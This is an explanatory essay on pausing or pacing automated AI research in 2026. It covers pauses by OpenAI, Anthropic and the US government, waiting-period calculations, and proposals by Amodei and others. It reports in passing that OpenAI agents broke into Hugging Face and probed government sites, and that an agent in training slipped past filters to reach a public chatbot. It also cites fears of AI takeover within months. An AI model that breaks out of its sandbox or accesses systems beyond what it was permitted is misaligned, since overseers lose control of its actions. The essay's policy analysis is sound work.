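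Willison's blog also includes a proposal for a partial reversal. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else could use it. The leader would lose the advantage of having the best automated researcher, and a competitor could use that researcher to take the lead. The rule might slow the leader and let the others catch up, but it wouldn't halt progress unless the others stopped too.

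If companies stopped using AI for research, they would still have the better algorithms it had produced, and models capable of doing research would still exist. A company that had promised to stop could break its promise by giving its researchers access again, and a secret project with a stolen copy could carry on without most of the experts it would once have needed. Inspectors would still have to tell research from customer work. A company that wants to reverse the crossing can probably do so, at least for itself. The world can't return to a time before such models existed, although it could restrict the chips they run on.

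### Recognising the line at the time

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests that people would struggle to agree on when they had crossed the line. That threshold had a written definition and concerned a single company, yet Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators with months of access still disagreed about whether the company had met it in July. Even METR's later estimate of 1.9 was too close to the required 2 to settle the question.

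A better definition would be of limited help. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the threshold has been hard to apply, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of it among the year's policy changes. Evaluators can at least try to measure a doubling. To know when a halt had become infeasible, they would also have to judge how quickly governments could act, how many chips were hidden and how much algorithms would improve.

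For that reason, a government that wanted to keep the option of a halt would do better to set a trigger well before any plausible line than to try to find the line. It might act on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows, or on an observed speed-up of 1.5 times instead of 2. Either trigger would cause more false alarms, and an unnecessary halt would be expensive and might discredit the next one. A milder first response, such as compulsory outside evaluators, would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

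Anthropic has written that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In November, Anthropic applied its own trigger, using forecasts it didn't publish, and itself decided what would follow. To rely on such a trigger, governments would need to see those forecasts and have someone other than the company decide whether the trigger had been met.

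## Halting before or after the line

Anthropic didn't have to stop anything when it met its threshold in November. But AI companies stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models. AI systems were already doing much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI by then, so these cases are the closest thing to a test of whether automated research can be halted.

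### What stopped in 2026

| Who decided | What stopped | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July | Work on later models, which a withdrawal doesn't cover |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Other training and research |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Research by people and by weaker models |
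| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Research with existing models |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | The same research with older models, and safety research with the new one |

Only the June order came from a government. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal. US officials can evidently act against a frontier company under existing law. But the order wasn't a halt, because Anthropic could keep developing its next model.

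OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) covered the announcement on 18 August, though *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July. The pause affected only some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task.

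The September pause went much further, and is the closest any company has come to halting automated research. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to use an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped this training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Automated researchers need tools to run code and launch experiments, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI's best ones as well as its training runs.

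Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, but the broader pause was probably shorter. Condon reports that OpenAI decided on the broader pause a few hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday 25 September, about six days before work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI therefore began the broader pause about five days after the incident. If research were moving ten times as fast, five days would produce as much progress as about seven weeks does today.

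Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training a new model, is longer but may slow AI progress very little. Anthropic can use the time to improve its existing models or find better methods for the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and thinks the project's model slightly underestimates this effect.

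Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November anyway. In StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asks whether the company might just have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its chips to the next stage, as usual. Another replies that Amodei made the promise so publicly that someone would probably blow the whistle if it were a cover for a routine change. A third notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd to do for show.

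Partly automated research didn't prevent any of these stops. The companies' managers controlled the chips and could stop the jobs running on them. But each stop applied to one company, and its competitors could continue. While OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic's models kept improving about twice as fast as before.

### Proposals to slow the whole field

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees from every US frontier AI company signed a letter asking the government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. According to Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support.

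The letter calls for tools to slow AI progress but doesn't specify when to use them. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, since people who want a brief slowdown and people who want a long halt both need such tools. Nobody has settled how the tools would work. One person quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* prefers a speed limit to a pause but has no idea how to impose one or measure the speed.

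The Institute for Progress recommends test sites for verification technology. These would let a government begin preparing before it had decided how much to slow AI down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps in September:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
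3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step would slow the field, and companies can't easily take it alone. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation. It would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. It would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

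Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new advanced model to help build its successors. The report's figures match the essay, but the commitment is narrower than the report suggests. According to the passage of the essay quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the wait applies only to using models that advance the frontier for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment.

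Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. A waiting period ends on a fixed date even without progress on safety, but a limit like Altman's could become a halt if safety research stalled, provided that someone other than the companies decided when to raise it.

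### How a waiting period acts on the feedback loop

The feedback loop speeds up when a company uses each new model to develop the next one. A waiting period delays that use, but the company can meanwhile continue its research with the previous model, so the research is set back by less than the length of the wait.

Suppose research goes *q* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the company has to wait *W* days before using the new one. In those *W* days, the old model does work that the new one could have done in *W*/*q* days. The delay for each generation is

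*W* × (1 − 1/*q*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by about 5 days, a 60-day wait by 20, and a 90-day wait by 30. If the model makes research twice as fast, the delay is half as long as the wait. The delays add up over several generations of models.

Two detailed estimates both use models from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
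|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians. The last is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. With a *q* of 1.5, the simple formula would give their figures after six to eight generations of models, which seems a reasonable number. Lifland calls his assumptions generous because he has the longer wait start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

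Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the "extra year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström is harsher about the 14-day wait. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Even if Anthropic stopped all its research during every wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

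A waiting period would matter more if the loop became very fast. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. When a new generation takes months, a 14-day wait is a small part of the cycle, but if automated researchers could build a better model every few days, the wait would become the slowest step. A 14-day wait would limit the loop to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. This wouldn't cap progress, since each generation could still bring a large improvement, but it would give people some time between generations, even at a company that had crossed the line.

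Much of the research would be unaffected. People could keep working, as could every model that had finished its wait, and the company could still buy chips and run experiments. Anthropic's voluntary wait also wouldn't bind its competitors. If Anthropic released a new model to customers during the 14 days, another AI company could use it for research immediately.

A company could also avoid a wait by improving its model in many small steps, none large enough to count as a new model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests comparing each version with the last one to complete its wait, so that the small steps add up and the company eventually has to wait.

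Under that proposal, the company would file a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with an auditor, who would then know exactly which version was waiting and when its wait began. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one version early, for example to respond to a model that was already causing damage.

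The rule would let the company keep training a model while it waits, because annawang worries that blocking further training would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Blocking it would also let better algorithms accumulate and cause a jump in capabilities once training resumed. Allowing training is reasonable in a rule about safety testing, but it makes the rule less useful for slowing or halting AI progress.

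The simplest way to strengthen a waiting period is to lengthen it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule under which only models that finished training at least nine months ago could help with AI research. Companies would lose most of the benefit of their latest models for this research, since a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest ones at today's pace of progress. Inspectors would still have to distinguish AI research from other work.

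### Whether to stop now or later

Some people would rather pause later, when AI reaches human level. They expect AI to be dangerous only after that point, and hope that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens, who wants a pause as soon as possible, defines human level as being able to do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. A pause at that level would probably start after the line. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI fully automates AI research before it can do nearly all white-collar work.

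Dickens argues that AI good enough to speed up safety research would speed up other AI research even more, because it is easier to tell whether a model is more capable than whether it is safer. AI tends to be best at tasks with results that are easy to measure. But Claude agents also did very well on a safety problem with a clear score, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to larger models.

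Dickens also argues that a developer that plans to stop at the last moment will then have to weigh a disaster that may never happen against a certain loss of money and of its lead. He can't imagine developers judging the risk rationally under that much pressure. And he warns that cheap AI labour could change the economy so much that a plan made today would no longer work.

The best-known argument against having paused earlier comes from Amodei, who writes in his September essay that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

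That is a good reason to prefer time in 2026 to time in 2023, but a weaker reason to wait any longer, and Amodei himself wants to slow down now. It also covers only one use of the time, which is learning from the models. Governments could have spent those three years building controls on compute, which would have been useful even if nobody learned much from the models. A government that started in 2023 might have had secure controls inside chips by now, according to Scher and colleagues' estimates.

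Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, combines restraint with automated safety research in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He hopes for a period when AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not capable enough to overpower people. Holding back capabilities would lengthen this period, and AI systems could help people coordinate and enforce the restraint. On this view, the best time to slow down is late, but before AI becomes too dangerous to use. That moment would be easy to miss, given how hard it was to agree on whether Anthropic had met a written threshold.

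A rough way to compare an early halt with a late one is to multiply the chance of achieving each by the value of the time it would gain. If researchers would learn twice as much from a month studying next year's models as from a month studying today's, waiting is better only if the chance of a halt falls by less than half. This calculation leaves out the risk of a disaster in the meantime, which favors halting early. Amodei and Carlsmith mostly give reasons to think the time will be more valuable later, while Dickens mostly gives reasons to think the chance of a halt will fall.

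A company can also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. In the model, moving customers' compute to safety research early reduces the risk of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

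This is evidence against slowing down only if Gan's assumptions are right. Gan chose the starting risks for illustration, and the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a long halt would do. Even the best results leave an enormous risk. Lifland thinks that reducing it to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

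Dickens admits that the chance of a halt might rise, because job losses could make the public angry enough to demand one. Public alarm might have the same effect. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed incidents with its agents, and Amodei says he decided that AI must slow down because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI has been speeding up its own development. So alarming events can change what companies do within weeks.

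So far, they have led only to short stops. No one was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the economic damage was small. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A disaster like that might make a long halt politically possible, but this would help only if the disaster were frightening enough to make governments act and mild enough that a halt could still do some good.

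The financial stakes are also rising. A commenter on Dickens' post asked how a stock-market listing would affect a company's ability to pause. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its new shareholders could lose a lot of money from a long halt. They don't seem to have minded a short delay, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though one day's trading could have many causes.

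Some people think there is no time left to wait for public opinion. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who shares his forecast has little reason to delay a pause in order to study better models.

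### The objection about China

The most common political objection to a halt is that China would continue. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people want to stop American progress because "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that ...". Condon reports that Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping earlier that week to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

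The strength of this objection depends on how long the halt lasts. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would have set American progress back 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. If China didn't slow down at all, this would use up between 30% and 80% of the lead. The 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks, which the United States could easily absorb. A halt of several years would cause a delay many times longer than the lead.

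Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Better security would also help, because a competitor that stole the leader's newest model would catch up at once. Improving security is one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's pretraining delay.

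Lifland takes the objection more seriously, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Trump's. He thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable, because the lead is far shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

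Trump's objection would be stronger after the line. If China had automated its AI research and was making progress ten times as fast as today, it would make as much progress during a three-month American halt as it now makes in two and a half years. The United States would find it harder to stop first as a gesture of good faith, and both countries would have less time to build ways to check on each other. This is a reason to negotiate early, even for someone who wants the halt to come later.

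### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies decide how fast AI should develop. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei's proposals would also benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what he wants the law to require of its competitors. Karpf expects him to revise them if they hinder the company.

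Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He fears that evaluators without this backing would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

Other critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed.

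Anthropic's later actions count somewhat against this. It delayed its next training run and promised to hold back its newest models for 14 days, which a company that cared only about speed wouldn't have done. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the gap shows how much competition limits what a company will do alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

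Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also adds to the competition it complains about. Amodei's strategy is to lead the field so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says the strategy works to some extent even when Anthropic is behind. Anthropic could therefore slow down and keep some of its influence.

A law would remove much of this problem, since every American company would have to wait equally long. But officials would have to judge when a model was too dangerous to train or use, and Lifland expects people to contest those judgments because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. He still wants officials to have this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
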